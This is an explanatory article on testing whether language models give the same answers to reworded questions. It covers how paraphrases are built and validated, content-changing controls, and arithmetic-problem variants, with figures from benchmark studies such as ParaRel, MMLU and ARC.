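# Paraphrase and prompt-template invariance as a test of whether a language model's answers depend on question content

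## What the test asks and what a result can mean

An evaluator can check whether a language model's answers depend on what a question asks by rewording the question and asking it again. The correct answer stays the same, so the model's answer should too. For example, BERT-large, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, was tested on the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ..." with Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to ..." with Madagascar. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) reports this example and introduces ParaRel, a collection of such rewordings.

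Pauw had only one birthplace, so something other than the content of the sentence affected at least one of the two answers. BERT-large may still have stored the fact, since it produced Amsterdam once, and the name Pauw may have had some influence on both answers. But anyone who had tried only "was born in" would have concluded that the model knew Pauw's birthplace, without seeing that its answer changes when three words of the prompt change.

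### What goes into a prompt and how evaluators score the reply

The test questions usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. An *item* is one benchmark question with its correct answer, regardless of how the question is worded. A *paraphrase* of an item asks the same thing in other words and has the same correct answer. The model usually receives the question in a prompt, where a *prompt template* surrounds it with an instruction, labels such as "Question:", separators, a format for the options and a required form of reply.

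An item from the MMLU benchmark, reprinted in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difference between a question's content and its template. The question is which fallacy consists of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The options are (A) appeal to ignorance, (B) double negative, (C) equivocation and (D) burden of proof, and the correct answer is A. The question and the four phrases are content, while the letters, brackets and line breaks belong to the template. An evaluator could number the options from 1 to 4 without changing the question's meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) lists other parts of the template that researchers have varied, including the delimiters, the wording of the instruction and the solved examples that precede the question in many prompts.

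Four benchmarks recur in this work. GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems with numerical answers. MMLU has four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, has multiple-choice science questions from school exams (ARC-AGI is a different benchmark). SimpleQA has factual questions that each have a single short answer, and its graders mark each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted.

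An evaluator can score a multiple-choice item by letting the model write a reply and then looking for the chosen option in it. The protocol in *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a separate language model to extract the option, with instructions not to solve the question itself, and then compares the extracted option with the answer key. Replies with no clear choice, or with several conflicting ones, get their own code.

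The alternative needs no written reply. The prompt ends in "Answer:" and the evaluator computes how probable the model makes each option as the continuation. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a shared task on Arabic and Islamic culture, compares only the probabilities of the letters. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores the full text of each option, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

log p(option | prompt) = Σⱼ log p(tokenⱼ | prompt, earlier tokens of the option)

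It then divides the sum by the number of tokens, because each extra token lowers the total and would put long options at a disadvantage. This works for open-weight models, but closed models do not expose the necessary probabilities, so the same study scored their generated text instead. The two methods can give different answers. *QVAC Genesis III* points out that option probabilities leave out what the model would have written, including any correction halfway through. An evaluator who compares answers across wordings therefore has to use the same scoring method for all of them.

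### The invariance condition and its companion

Write f(q) for the answer that the evaluator records when the model receives question q. This is the extracted letter, name or number, so two replies can differ in phrasing and still count as the same answer. Let T be a rewrite that preserves meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, state the requirement on a reliable system as

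f(T(q)) = f(q).

An *invariance test* checks this equation for a chosen set of items and rewrites. It compares a model's answers across versions of an item that should all receive the same answer. The tester has to make a decision about each part of the equation.

The evaluator must first establish that T preserves the correct answer. The size of the edit doesn't settle this, according to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that grade texts. Changing two words can alter the correct verdict, while rewriting a paragraph can leave it unchanged. The study had human annotators decide whether the edits preserved the verdict, because using a model to certify the edits would make a test of models circular.

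The evaluator also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. Faghih and colleagues treat 0.25 and 1/4 as one answer, and Elazar and colleagues do not count a city and its country as contradictory birthplaces. Many systems generate their replies partly at random, so an answer can change even when the prompt stays the same. The *rerun baseline* is the rate at which answers change when the evaluator runs the identical prompt again, and instability below that rate is not evidence that wording affects the answers. *FormInv* (2026) found almost no variation between reruns in nine models on mathematical statements, so the paraphrases had to account for the differences there.

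The companion condition concerns edits that do change the correct answer. An edit E that turns "What is the capital of Wales?" into "What is the capital of Scotland?" moves the correct answer from Cardiff to Edinburgh, and the model should move with it. With a(q) for the correct answer to q:

f(E(q)) = a(E(q)), where a(E(q)) ≠ a(q).

This kind of edit is a *content-changing control*. Chen and colleagues require only that the verdict change. That would be too lenient for factual questions, since a model that wrongly changed its answer from Cardiff to Dublin would pass.

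Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a related notion from mathematics called equivariance, written f(g(q)) = g′(f(q)). It means that a change g in the input q must produce a matching change g′ in the output f(q). A model can be equivariant and still get every answer wrong. For example, if adding one apple to an arithmetic problem changes the right answer from 7 to 8, a model that answers 8 and then 9 makes the matching change but is wrong both times.

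### A model that always replies "B"

A program that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question satisfies f(T(q)) = f(q) for any rewording T, even though its answers don't depend on the question. It would score 25% on a four-option benchmark whose correct letters are evenly distributed. A control that changes the question's content would expose the program whenever the new correct letter was not B. Shuffling the options would also expose it, provided the evaluator compared the text of the chosen options rather than their letters.

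Chen and colleagues prove this. Let S be the share of harmless edits after which a judge keeps its verdict, and R the share of content-changing edits after which it changes its verdict. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Every combination in between is possible, so a high S does not guarantee any minimum R. Averaging S and R does not help, because both of these useless judges score 0.5.

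The seven judges they tested, compared at a stability of at least 0.90, had S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, so they missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdict. They were judging whether scientific claims overreach the evidence, which is quite different from answering exam questions, so the figures should not be applied to exams. But the gap does show that the problem illustrated by the constant judge, high stability with little response to content, can occur in real models.

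Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of fact, regardless of the sentence's subject. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, while BERT-large was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate. Ranking by consistency alone would therefore put the baseline first.

Training a real model to be more consistent can also make it less accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT-base to make its predictions agree across paraphrases. When they left out the usual word-prediction training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%, below the constant baseline's 24.4% on the same facts. When they included word-prediction training, consistency rose only to 64.0%, but accuracy also improved a little.

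*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) describes a similar hazard outside language. The neural networks in that study trained only on additions to a graph that did not change the answer. A network could meet the training objective by responding less to added material, but this also made it less responsive to additions that did change the answer. For this kind of reason, Pres and colleagues, who favor training for consistency, want to keep a separate objective for correctness.

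Poor accuracy reveals a model that always gives the same answer. A model that relies on a *shortcut* is harder to detect. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct answer on a benchmark without the knowledge or reasoning the item is meant to test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that multiple-choice questions from popular benchmarks can often be answered without seeing the question. A model that uses only the options will give the same answer however the question is reworded, and it can still score respectably.

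Paraphrasing may expose some effects of *contamination*, the presence of benchmark items or close copies of them in a model's training data, but miss others. Nwadike and colleagues define memorization as near-exact retrieval that typically survives only small surface changes, so a thorough paraphrase should disrupt it. A model that loosely associates a question's subject with its published answer could still answer the paraphrase correctly, but it would then fail on an edit that keeps the subject and changes the correct answer.

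### Reading the two results together

Chen and colleagues set out the possible outcomes for judges in a two-by-two table. The version below adapts it to question answering and is stricter, requiring the answer to change to the new correct one.

| | Follows a content change | Ignores a content change |
|---|---|---|
| Stable under paraphrase | What one would expect of a model that uses the question. A shortcut that happens to track both kinds of edit remains possible. | The answer comes from something the edit left alone, such as a fixed habit, the options or a remembered answer. |
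| Unstable under paraphrase | Content has some influence and so does wording. With few options, some of the correct moves may be luck. | No evidence that content decides the answer. Guessing, wording or chance variation could each explain it. |

Invariance tests alone cannot distinguish between the two cells in the top row. Content-changing controls alone are also insufficient, because of the models in the bottom row. A model whose answers change after any edit will also change its answers after an edit that matters, so it would look sensitive to content under the lenient rule, which counts any change. The stricter rule helps, but less so when there are only two or four answer options.

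A failed paraphrase test is also limited evidence, since it shows only that wording influenced the answer. A model in the bottom left cell may use the question's content fairly well but be thrown off by an unusual phrase, which is a different fault from ignoring the content. Most models will fall into different cells on different items, so it is useful to report a pair of rates and the kinds of edit that produced them.

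### Stable answers and correct answers

A result in either row of the table doesn't guarantee that the model answered the original item correctly. BERT-large named Cardiff as the capital of Wales under three wordings, which is correct, but it also named Microsoft instead of Yahoo as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three wordings. For the developer of iCloud, it gave three different wrong answers, Microsoft, Google and Sony. Elazar and colleagues define consistency without requiring correct answers, and they measure accuracy separately. Their strictest measure credits a fact only if the model gets it right under every wording. BERT-large scored 48.1% on accuracy and 29.5% on this stricter measure.

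The iCloud answers also show that the result depends on what the evaluator counts. A *correctness flip* is a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between two versions of an item, so three different wrong answers contain no flip. The *accuracy drop* is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the altered ones, in percentage points. It can also hide flips, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Faghih and colleagues found that the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on a set of factual questions whether they scored the original wording or the majority result across paraphrases, but the grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between the two on 23% of the questions.

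Some instability probably comes from missing knowledge. A model that lacks a fact still has to produce an answer, and small differences in wording may change which one it produces. In the ParaRel experiments, BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 65.2% of paraphrase pairs for facts it got right under at least one wording, and in 48.1% for facts it never got right. Missing knowledge therefore explains only part of the instability, since over a third of the pairs disagreed even on facts the model could produce.

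### Where the tests come from

Software engineers have long used metamorphic testing, in which they change a program's input in a way that should have a predictable effect and check how the two outputs relate. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted it to language processing in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) as CheckList, a method and software tool. A CheckList *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the model's prediction, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should affect the prediction in a known way. For example, "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicate questions, but replacing England with Turkey in one of them should change the prediction to non-duplicate. Both tests compare predictions with each other, so they don't need text labeled with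 correct answers.

Commercial systems from late 2019 did badly on some of these tests. Google's sentiment service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases when the testers changed the place name. When they added a plainly negative phrase such as "You are lame," it rated the tweet noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

*Contrast sets* test how a model responds to changes in content. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had specialists make small edits to test items, usually changing the correct answer. In one item about the order of events, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reversed the order. An adversarial example is nearly the opposite, because the edit changes the model's answer but not the correct one. A model passes a contrast set only if it answers every version correctly, including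 the original.

On film reviews, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original items to 84.2% on the edited ones, and it passed 77.8% of the sets. People tested on a sample of the same items scored about 94% on both versions, so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder. Gardner and colleagues describe the method as having only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model departs from the correct pattern of answers near an item, but a pass cannot confirm that it follows the pattern, because nobody can write out every possible edit.

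ParaRel applied the paraphrase test to stored facts. It contains 328 phrasings of 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. For a fact with n phrasings, the consistency score is the share of the n(n−1)/2 pairs of phrasings that get the same answer. If seven of eight phrasings get the same answer and the eighth gets a different one, 21 of the 28 pairs agree and the score is 75%. The models chose only among plausible answers for each relation, such as cities for a birthplace, which made the task easier. Even so, BERT-large's consistency ranged from 92% on capitals to 44% on ownership.

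BERT is long out of date, and its 61% is not an estimate for current systems, but newer models also give unstable answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested a later set of models on paraphrased questions from six benchmarks and found that, on average, 15% to 30% of the questions received at least two different answers.

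## Rewording factual questions without changing what they ask

A paraphrase that drops a condition or renames a concept is a different question, and a model may be right to answer it differently. The quality of the paraphrases therefore limits what an invariance test can show. Published studies differ widely in how they write paraphrases and how carefully they check them, so readers need to know the method before interpreting the score.

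### From the original question to a set of paraphrases

The evaluator first decides whether to reword the question, the options or both. Rewording only the question is safer because the options often contain the term that the item tests. If the options are reworded too, the item also tests whether the model recognizes the answer under another name. Navarro Carranza (2025) left the options unchanged in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*.

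Some words have to stay the same wherever they occur, including names, technical terms, numbers, units and any condition that affects the answer. Navarro Carranza instructed the rewriting model to keep numbers, units and entities verbatim. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) instructed theirs to preserve the subject's terminology. For SQuAD, one of their benchmarks, in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, they also protected the answer phrase in the passage, because if it were reworded, a correct reply would no longer match the answer key.

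Both studies used a language model to write the paraphrases, mainly because they needed so many. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases for each of 52,935 questions, about 265,000 in total. A person writing one a minute would need more than 4,400 hours. The model refused to paraphrase another 31 questions, typically because they contained explicit language, and the researchers left these out.

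The evaluator should then check the rewrites and discard the faulty ones before anyone looks at the tested model's answers. If the evaluator looked for faulty rewrites only among those that changed the answer, the faulty ones that happened to leave it unchanged would stay in the set and count as successes, and the model would look more stable than it is.

The handling of items whose rewrites fail also affects the result. Navarro Carranza tried up to three more times, then restored the original question. This keeps the number of items constant, but a model that answers deterministically will give the same answer to the same text. If one item in five fell back to its original wording, a drop of 10 points on the reworded items would appear as a drop of 8 across all items. Leaving such items out of both versions, and reporting how many there were, avoids the problem.

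### Synonyms, sentence structure and free paraphrase

Synonym substitution replaces words without changing the sentence structure. It is easy to specify, but few words are interchangeable in every context, and many technical terms have no synonym. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models substitute synonyms correctly. Its procedure, AUGMENT, produces five kinds of paraphrase: changed prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 paraphrased texts from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and human annotators judged 4,452 of the paraphrases.

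Only 62% of DeepSeek's synonym paraphrases were valid. The most common fault in synonym paraphrases was a word that sounded unnatural in context. But the models wrote up to five candidates for each text, and DeepSeek produced at least one valid synonym paraphrase for 98% of the texts. Generating several candidates and filtering them is therefore much better than accepting the first one.

Changing a sentence's structure is less likely to alter its terminology, since the words can stay the same. But language models do it poorly. When switching sentences between active and passive voice, GPT-4o produced valid results about 33% of the time and DeepSeek about 39%. The models often rearranged the sentence without changing the voice, added unrequested synonyms, or deleted content. Kostić and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by using a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical parts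 of a sentence. The parser checks whether a particular change is possible (a passive needs a direct object, for example), and the language model then makes only that change.

For a free paraphrase, the only instruction is to say the same thing differently. The results vary more, but the evaluator doesn't know which kinds of change they contain. When Chataigner and colleagues sorted free paraphrases with their automatic rules, most counted as formal style or synonym substitution and very few as changes of preposition. The rules accept too many cases, so these proportions are rough, but free paraphrasing evidently doesn't cover everything users might write.

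People can also do the rewriting. Specialists wrote the edits for the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, and someone who knows the subject will notice when a phrase is the name of a theory. Rewriting by hand is feasible for a few hundred items and may be the best option when the terminology is difficult. Somebody else should still check the result, because a person can also drop a condition by accident.

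### Checking that the meaning has survived

Fluency is a poor sign that a paraphrase has kept a question's meaning. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, the researchers inspected 50 paraphrases from each of three models. Of GPT-OSS 20B's paraphrases, 100% were fluent and 96% kept the original meaning. The figures were 94% and 78% for Qwen3 4B, and 96% and 62% for Gemma 3 27B, which was the largest model but the least faithful.

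Human judgment is the usual standard for whether a paraphrase asks the same question as the original. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students compared each paraphrase with the original question, and the majority decided. They saw only the two questions, so a model's answer could not influence them. A paraphrase passed if it did not add, remove or change any key entity, relation or condition, and kept the intent that determines the answer.

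Annotators agree more about some kinds of rewording than others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. In the study by Chataigner and colleagues, it was 0.75 to 0.79 for formal style but only 0.16 to 0.23 for synonyms. Most of the disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, so the low figures don't show that people can't tell whether the meaning has changed. Two of the three annotators were also not native English speakers.

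Kappa can also be low when nearly all the paraphrases are good, because two people who approve almost everything will often agree by chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) mentions this problem and mixes deliberately flawed paraphrases in with the real ones, which also shows whether the annotators are paying attention.

A second language model can do the checking on a larger scale. The model judge in *Brittlebench* agreed with the human experts in 94% of cases. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators reviewed 1,072 pairs that an automatic pipeline had accepted and agreed with it in 96.9% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Faghih and colleagues report a similar check of about 1,250 pairs, with agreement above 92% on every benchmark. The two studies have the same number of pairs for each of the three benchmarks they share, so they probably draw on the same annotations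 and should not count as independent confirmation.

Even a small error rate matters when each item has several paraphrases. If 3% of paraphrases were faulty and the faults were independent, about 14% of items with five paraphrases would contain at least one faulty one (1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14). Not every fault changes the answer, but 14% is close to the lower end of the 15% to 30% of questions that received more than one answer in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. An evaluator who counts an item as unstable after a single changed answer therefore needs a set with very few faulty paraphrases.

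Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if all their model judges accepted it. The instability remained even as they made this filter stricter in steps. This is good evidence that bad paraphrases don't fully explain the instability, at least for their questions.

Automatic checks take less work than human review but are much weaker. Chataigner and colleagues combined a similarity score with rules about grammar and naturalness, and compared the results with the human judgments. The annotators had approved 67% of the synonym paraphrases that passed the filter, and only 43% of the passing paraphrases that changed the grammatical voice. Navarro Carranza's automatic checks tested only whether a rewrite was not empty, differed from the original and was not much shorter, so a rewrite that replaced Mars with Venus would have passed.

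### When the rewriter is also the test subject

A model that paraphrases a question tends to use wording that is common in its own output. If the same model is then tested on these paraphrases, they may be easier for it than for other models. Models with similar training could have the same advantage. Chataigner and colleagues therefore did not test either of their rewriting models, and Navarro Carranza always used a rewriter from a different family.

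Kostić and colleagues tested the model they used as a rewriter, Llama-3.3-70B, and it showed no obvious advantage. It lost 9.3 points on MMLU with synonyms, while Mistral-Large, which had almost the same original score, lost 9.4. This is a single comparison, and an evaluator can avoid the issue by using a rewriter unrelated to the models being tested.

Even when a separate model rewrites the questions, the test isn't neutral, because that model's style affects the result. Navarro Carranza points out that his scores depend on both the model that answers and the model that rewrites. Using several rewriting models, or one fixed set of paraphrases for every model tested, would make it easier to separate their effects.

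*Silencer* (2025), which deals with the bias that arises when a language model generates benchmark items, includes a paraphrasing prompt that gives the rewriter the options and the correct answer. This helps the rewriter keep the answer correct, but it could also lead the rewriter to choose words that point toward the answer, so someone should check the reworded questions for new clues.

### Synonyms and syntax on MMLU

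Kostić and colleagues compared the effects of synonym substitution and syntactic change on 23 models, from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy dropped by 7.72 points on average with synonyms and 1.64 points with changes to sentence structure. The synonym drop was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models. They conclude that language models depend more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

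The example that the study uses to illustrate its method raises a doubt about this. The original item states that Abraham Maslow, an American psychologist, thought some motives more imperative to survival than others, and asks which approach expresses this. The synonym version changes "idea" to "concept," "motives" to "motivations," "imperative to survival" to "crucial to existence" and "approaches" to "methods." It also changes all four options:

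| Option | Original | Synonym version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
| B | Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| C | Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| D (correct) | Hierarchy of needs | Ladder of necessities |

Replacing "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with "Ladder of necessities" changes what the item tests. The original tested whether someone associates Maslow with his theory, while the new version tests whether they can recognize the theory from a loose paraphrase of its name. A psychology student could probably do this, since a ladder also has levels, but the original item did not require it. The rewriter made this change despite the instruction to preserve terminology.

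Part of the 7.72-point drop may therefore come from lost content rather than sensitivity to harmless rewording. This is an inference from one example. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewrites, so the share of MMLU items with the same problem is unknown.

The example also shows that the two kinds of rewrite are not directly comparable. The syntactic version puts both sentences in the passive and leaves the four answer options unchanged. If this is typical, the comparison between words and grammar is also a comparison between changing the answer options and leaving them alone. Syntactic changes also require a sentence that can be restructured, so some questions may have changed very little.

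The results on SQuAD fit this explanation. There, the rewriter had to leave the answer phrase unchanged, and the two kinds of rewrite had similar effects. Synonyms lowered the score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, by 3.38 points, and syntactic changes lowered it by 2.72. This evidence is not conclusive, because SQuAD is a different task with a different score. Repeating the MMLU experiment with synonyms only in the question would test the explanation directly.

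The pattern across models is also ambiguous. All 18 models that scored above 60% on the original MMLU questions lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points. The losses could be similar because the rewrites damaged a fixed share of the items, or because the models share a general weakness with unusual vocabulary. Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models tended to lose more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop. This is probably in part a floor effect, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give on four options, and had little room to drop further.

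Rankings on MMLU barely moved. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when the order is identical, was 0.98 for synonym changes and 0.99 for syntax changes. This means that at most about 1% of model pairs changed order. On SQuAD, τ was lower, at 0.93 for synonym changes and 0.87 for syntax changes. The original wording therefore works almost as well as paraphrases for ranking models on MMLU, but the drop in accuracy is more useful for estimating how often a model will be right for real users.

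### Free paraphrases of the question alone

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* avoids the problem with the options by rewording only the questions. The study covered 34 models and six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The researchers built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing one of six wordings for each question, then compared the scores on these versions with the score on the original.

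Most models did better on the original than on the mixed versions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored above the range of the mixed versions, five fell within the middle half of that range, and one did worse on the original. The ranking of the models was again fairly stable, with τ above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Scores therefore also fall when the options stay the same, so damage to answer terms, as in the Maslow example, cannot be the general explanation for such drops.

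However, the study's evidence that the paraphrases were accurate is weak and rests mainly on the tested models' answers. The number of different answers rose as the researchers added more paraphrases, and they took this as a sign that the paraphrases were good. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers, so this would also happen with paraphrases that asked something else. Average accuracy was 54% for both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which suggests that the two were of similar quality, whether good or bad. The researchers left manual checks for later work.

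It does provide a real example of the program that always replies "B." Four of the weakest models, among them Falcon-7B and two versions of BLOOM, had the same score as one another on each of the six benchmarks, with scores ranging from 22% to 27%. They most likely chose the same option number every time. Consistency correlated negatively with accuracy among models of up to 15 billion parameters (−0.51) and positively among larger models (0.79).

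Navarro Carranza ran a smaller test on two models of 7 billion parameters, with about 300 questions each from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. When the questions were reworded, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on ARC-Easy and from 89% to 83% on ARC-Challenge. Mistral's fell from 84% to 74% and from 75% to 69%. Most of the answers whose correctness changed went from right to wrong, but a noticeable minority went from wrong to right.

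Navarro Carranza checked some of the paraphrases and found that the rewriters had occasionally added or omitted information, which can make the measured drops too large. Putting the original question back after a failed rewrite makes them too small. The difference between the two models is also hard to interpret because each answered questions that the other had rewritten, so Mistral's 10-point drop on ARC-Easy could be due to its own weakness or to Qwen's paraphrases.

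### What an average over paraphrases conceals

Averaging the change in accuracy over all paraphrases combines kinds of rewording that may have quite different effects. Chataigner and colleagues tested nine models on each of their five kinds of paraphrase, using BBQ and eight subjects from MMLU. On BBQ, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell by only 0.12% on average, but it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. These are relative changes, so a drop in accuracy from 50% to 49% would count as a 2% fall.

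The differences were larger within individual topics. For Gemma 3 12B, the strongest of the nine models, changes of voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on BBQ questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. On MMLU, changes of voice lowered its accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while synonyms raised it in econometrics by 5.56%. Much of this variation did not appear with free paraphrases, which lowered accuracy on the disability questions, for example, by only 3.49%.

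Reporting each kind of paraphrase separately makes sense, but some of these figures are weak evidence. The filter performed worst on changes of voice, so some of the fall in abstract algebra may come from bad paraphrases. That fall is also measured on a single subject, which has far fewer questions than the whole benchmark. Six of the nine models scored between 23% and 28% on the MMLU questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. One of these, Falcon-7B-Instruct, improved by 6% with synonyms, which is only about 1.5 percentage points. The Gemma results are more informative because that model scored 57%.

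### When the benchmark's own wording hides knowledge

The studies so far treat the original wording as the standard and count any fall in accuracy against the model. But the original is only one possible wording, and it may be an awkward one. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, examined this for tests that compare how probable a model finds the full text of each option. Their method, ParaEval, gives every option up to five additional wordings and uses the most probable one:

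score(option) = max over its wordings w of log p(w | question)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Janeiro and colleagues use the maximum because they want to know whether the model has the knowledge in any form. An average would measure whether the model responds well to every form.

Rewording only the correct option raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, from 72.3% to 79.9%. On ARC-Challenge, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gained about 14 points. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points.

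The comparison favors the correct option, so these gains do not by themselves show hidden knowledge. With one wording per option, a model that assigned probabilities at random would pick the correct answer 25% of the time. With six wordings of the correct answer and one of each wrong answer, it would do so 67% of the time, because six of the nine competing phrases would be correct. In practice, the wordings of one option will have related probabilities, so the advantage will usually be smaller. Still, the 1-billion-parameter model rose from 33.3% to 62.5% on MMLU under this comparison, and that gain is very unlikely to be due to knowledge alone. Janeiro and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound.

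Rewording every option is a fairer comparison, and it removes most of the gain. On ARC-Easy, the score fell from 72.3% to 70.4%. On ARC-Challenge, it rose by 1.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Many individual answers still changed. On ARC-Easy, 102 answers went from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In one ecology question, the model preferred "mutualism" to the correct "parasite-host," but it chose the correct option once "parasitism" was available as a wording. In another question, it correctly chose "They slow down" over "They speed up," but when the options became "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases," it gave the wrong one a very slightly higher probability. The benchmark's wording had hidden an association the model had in the first case, and had probably made the model look more knowledgeable than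 it was in the second.

Janeiro and colleagues found stronger evidence by training two models. One learned from ordinary English documents and the other from the same documents translated into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but largely kept the facts. The first scored 72.3% on ARC-Easy and the second 70.0%. With several wordings for every answer option, they scored 70.4% and 70.3%, which suggests that the original gap came from familiarity with particular phrases. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, the same method reversed the gap instead of closing it. The first model had led by 4.4 points, and the second now led by 1.3.

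The size of the effect also depended on which model wrote the paraphrases. When only the correct option was reworded, the 1-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag rose from 44.5% to 48.0% with paraphrases by Google's Gemini and to 59.0% with paraphrases by OpenAI's GPT-5.

These results suggest that accuracy can fall after paraphrasing because the new wording is less familiar to the model, even if the model has the knowledge and responds to the question. Accuracy can also rise if the new wording is more familiar. ParaEval itself is not an invariance test, because a model needs only one good wording per option to do well.

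### Deciding whether to accept a paraphrase

Reviewers can ask the same few questions about every rewrite. Most follow from the failures above, but reviewers can easily overlook whether the options still fit the question. Janeiro and colleagues had two annotators check 20 English paraphrases, and both rejected the same one. The question asked which two terms people use to describe weather, and one option was "wind direction and amount of erosion." The paraphrase changed this option to a description of how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows, which meant the same but no longer consisted of two terms.

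The table shows the questions applied to the two rewrites of the Maslow item. The reviewer should answer these questions without knowing how any tested model replied.

| Question for the reviewer | Syntactic version | Synonym version |
|---|---|---|
| Are all names, technical terms, numbers and units the same? | Yes. | No. All four options have lost their usual names. |
| Are all entities, relations and conditions still there, with nothing added? | Yes. | Doubtful. "Methods" is a poor word for psychological theories. |
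| Is the same option still the only correct one? | Yes. | Yes, if the reader can translate "Ladder of necessities" back. |
| Do the options still fit the question? | Yes. | Only loosely, because of "methods." |
| Is the wording free of new clues? | Yes. | Yes. |
| Could a fluent speaker have written it? | Yes, though it is rather stiff. | No. "Objective-establishing" is not normal English. |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |

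The synonym version is easy to repair. Restoring the four original options and the word "approaches" would make the question ask for the name of Maslow's theory again, while leaving several other words changed. The rewriting model in the Kostić study had to list all its substitutions, so a program could check such a list against a glossary of the subject and send any altered term to a human reviewer.

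## Varying the names, numbers and clauses of arithmetic problems

Arithmetic word problems allow more kinds of variation than factual questions, because a formula gives the correct answer for any numbers the evaluator puts in. A program can generate hundreds of versions of a problem together with their answers. But the versions don't all test the same thing, and part of the dispute over this research comes from treating them alike.

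### Three ways to change one problem

An example problem is "Maya has 4 boxes of 6 pens. She gives away 5 pens. How many pens are left?" With n boxes of k pens and g pens given away, the answer is nk − g, which here is 24 − 5 = 19. The table shows how an evaluator's changes to the problem affect the answer.

| Change | New version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Other names | Tom has 4 tins of 6 pencils and gives away 5 | 19 |
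| Irrelevant clause | "Two boxes are blue" | 19 |
| Other numbers | 7 boxes of 8 pens, 9 given away | 47 |
| Larger numbers | 38 boxes of 46 pens, 27 given away | 1,721 |
| Relevant step | Maya then buys 2 more boxes of 6 | 31 |

Only the first two changes test invariance, since only they leave the answer at 19. Changing the numbers is a control that changes the question's content, and the formula gives the new answer. A model that recalls the familiar version might still answer 19. Adding a relevant step makes the problem harder, and a model may get it wrong for that reason alone.

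Renumbering can also make a problem harder. The version with 38, 46 and 27 needs the same two operations as the original, but most people would find it hard to do in their heads. A model that writes 38 × 46 − 27 = 1,731 has set the problem up correctly but made an arithmetic error, while one that writes 38 + 46 − 27 = 57 has misread the problem. An evaluator who scores only the final number records the same failure for both.

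*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for advanced mathematics problems. Its surface variants rename the variables and leave the solution unchanged, while its kernel variants also change the answer but keep the same solution steps. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 51.5% of the original problems. Its score fell by 4.7 points on the renamed problems and by 12.9 points on the kernel variants. The new values may have made the kernel variants harder, so the drop on the renamed problems is cleaner evidence of sensitivity to wording.

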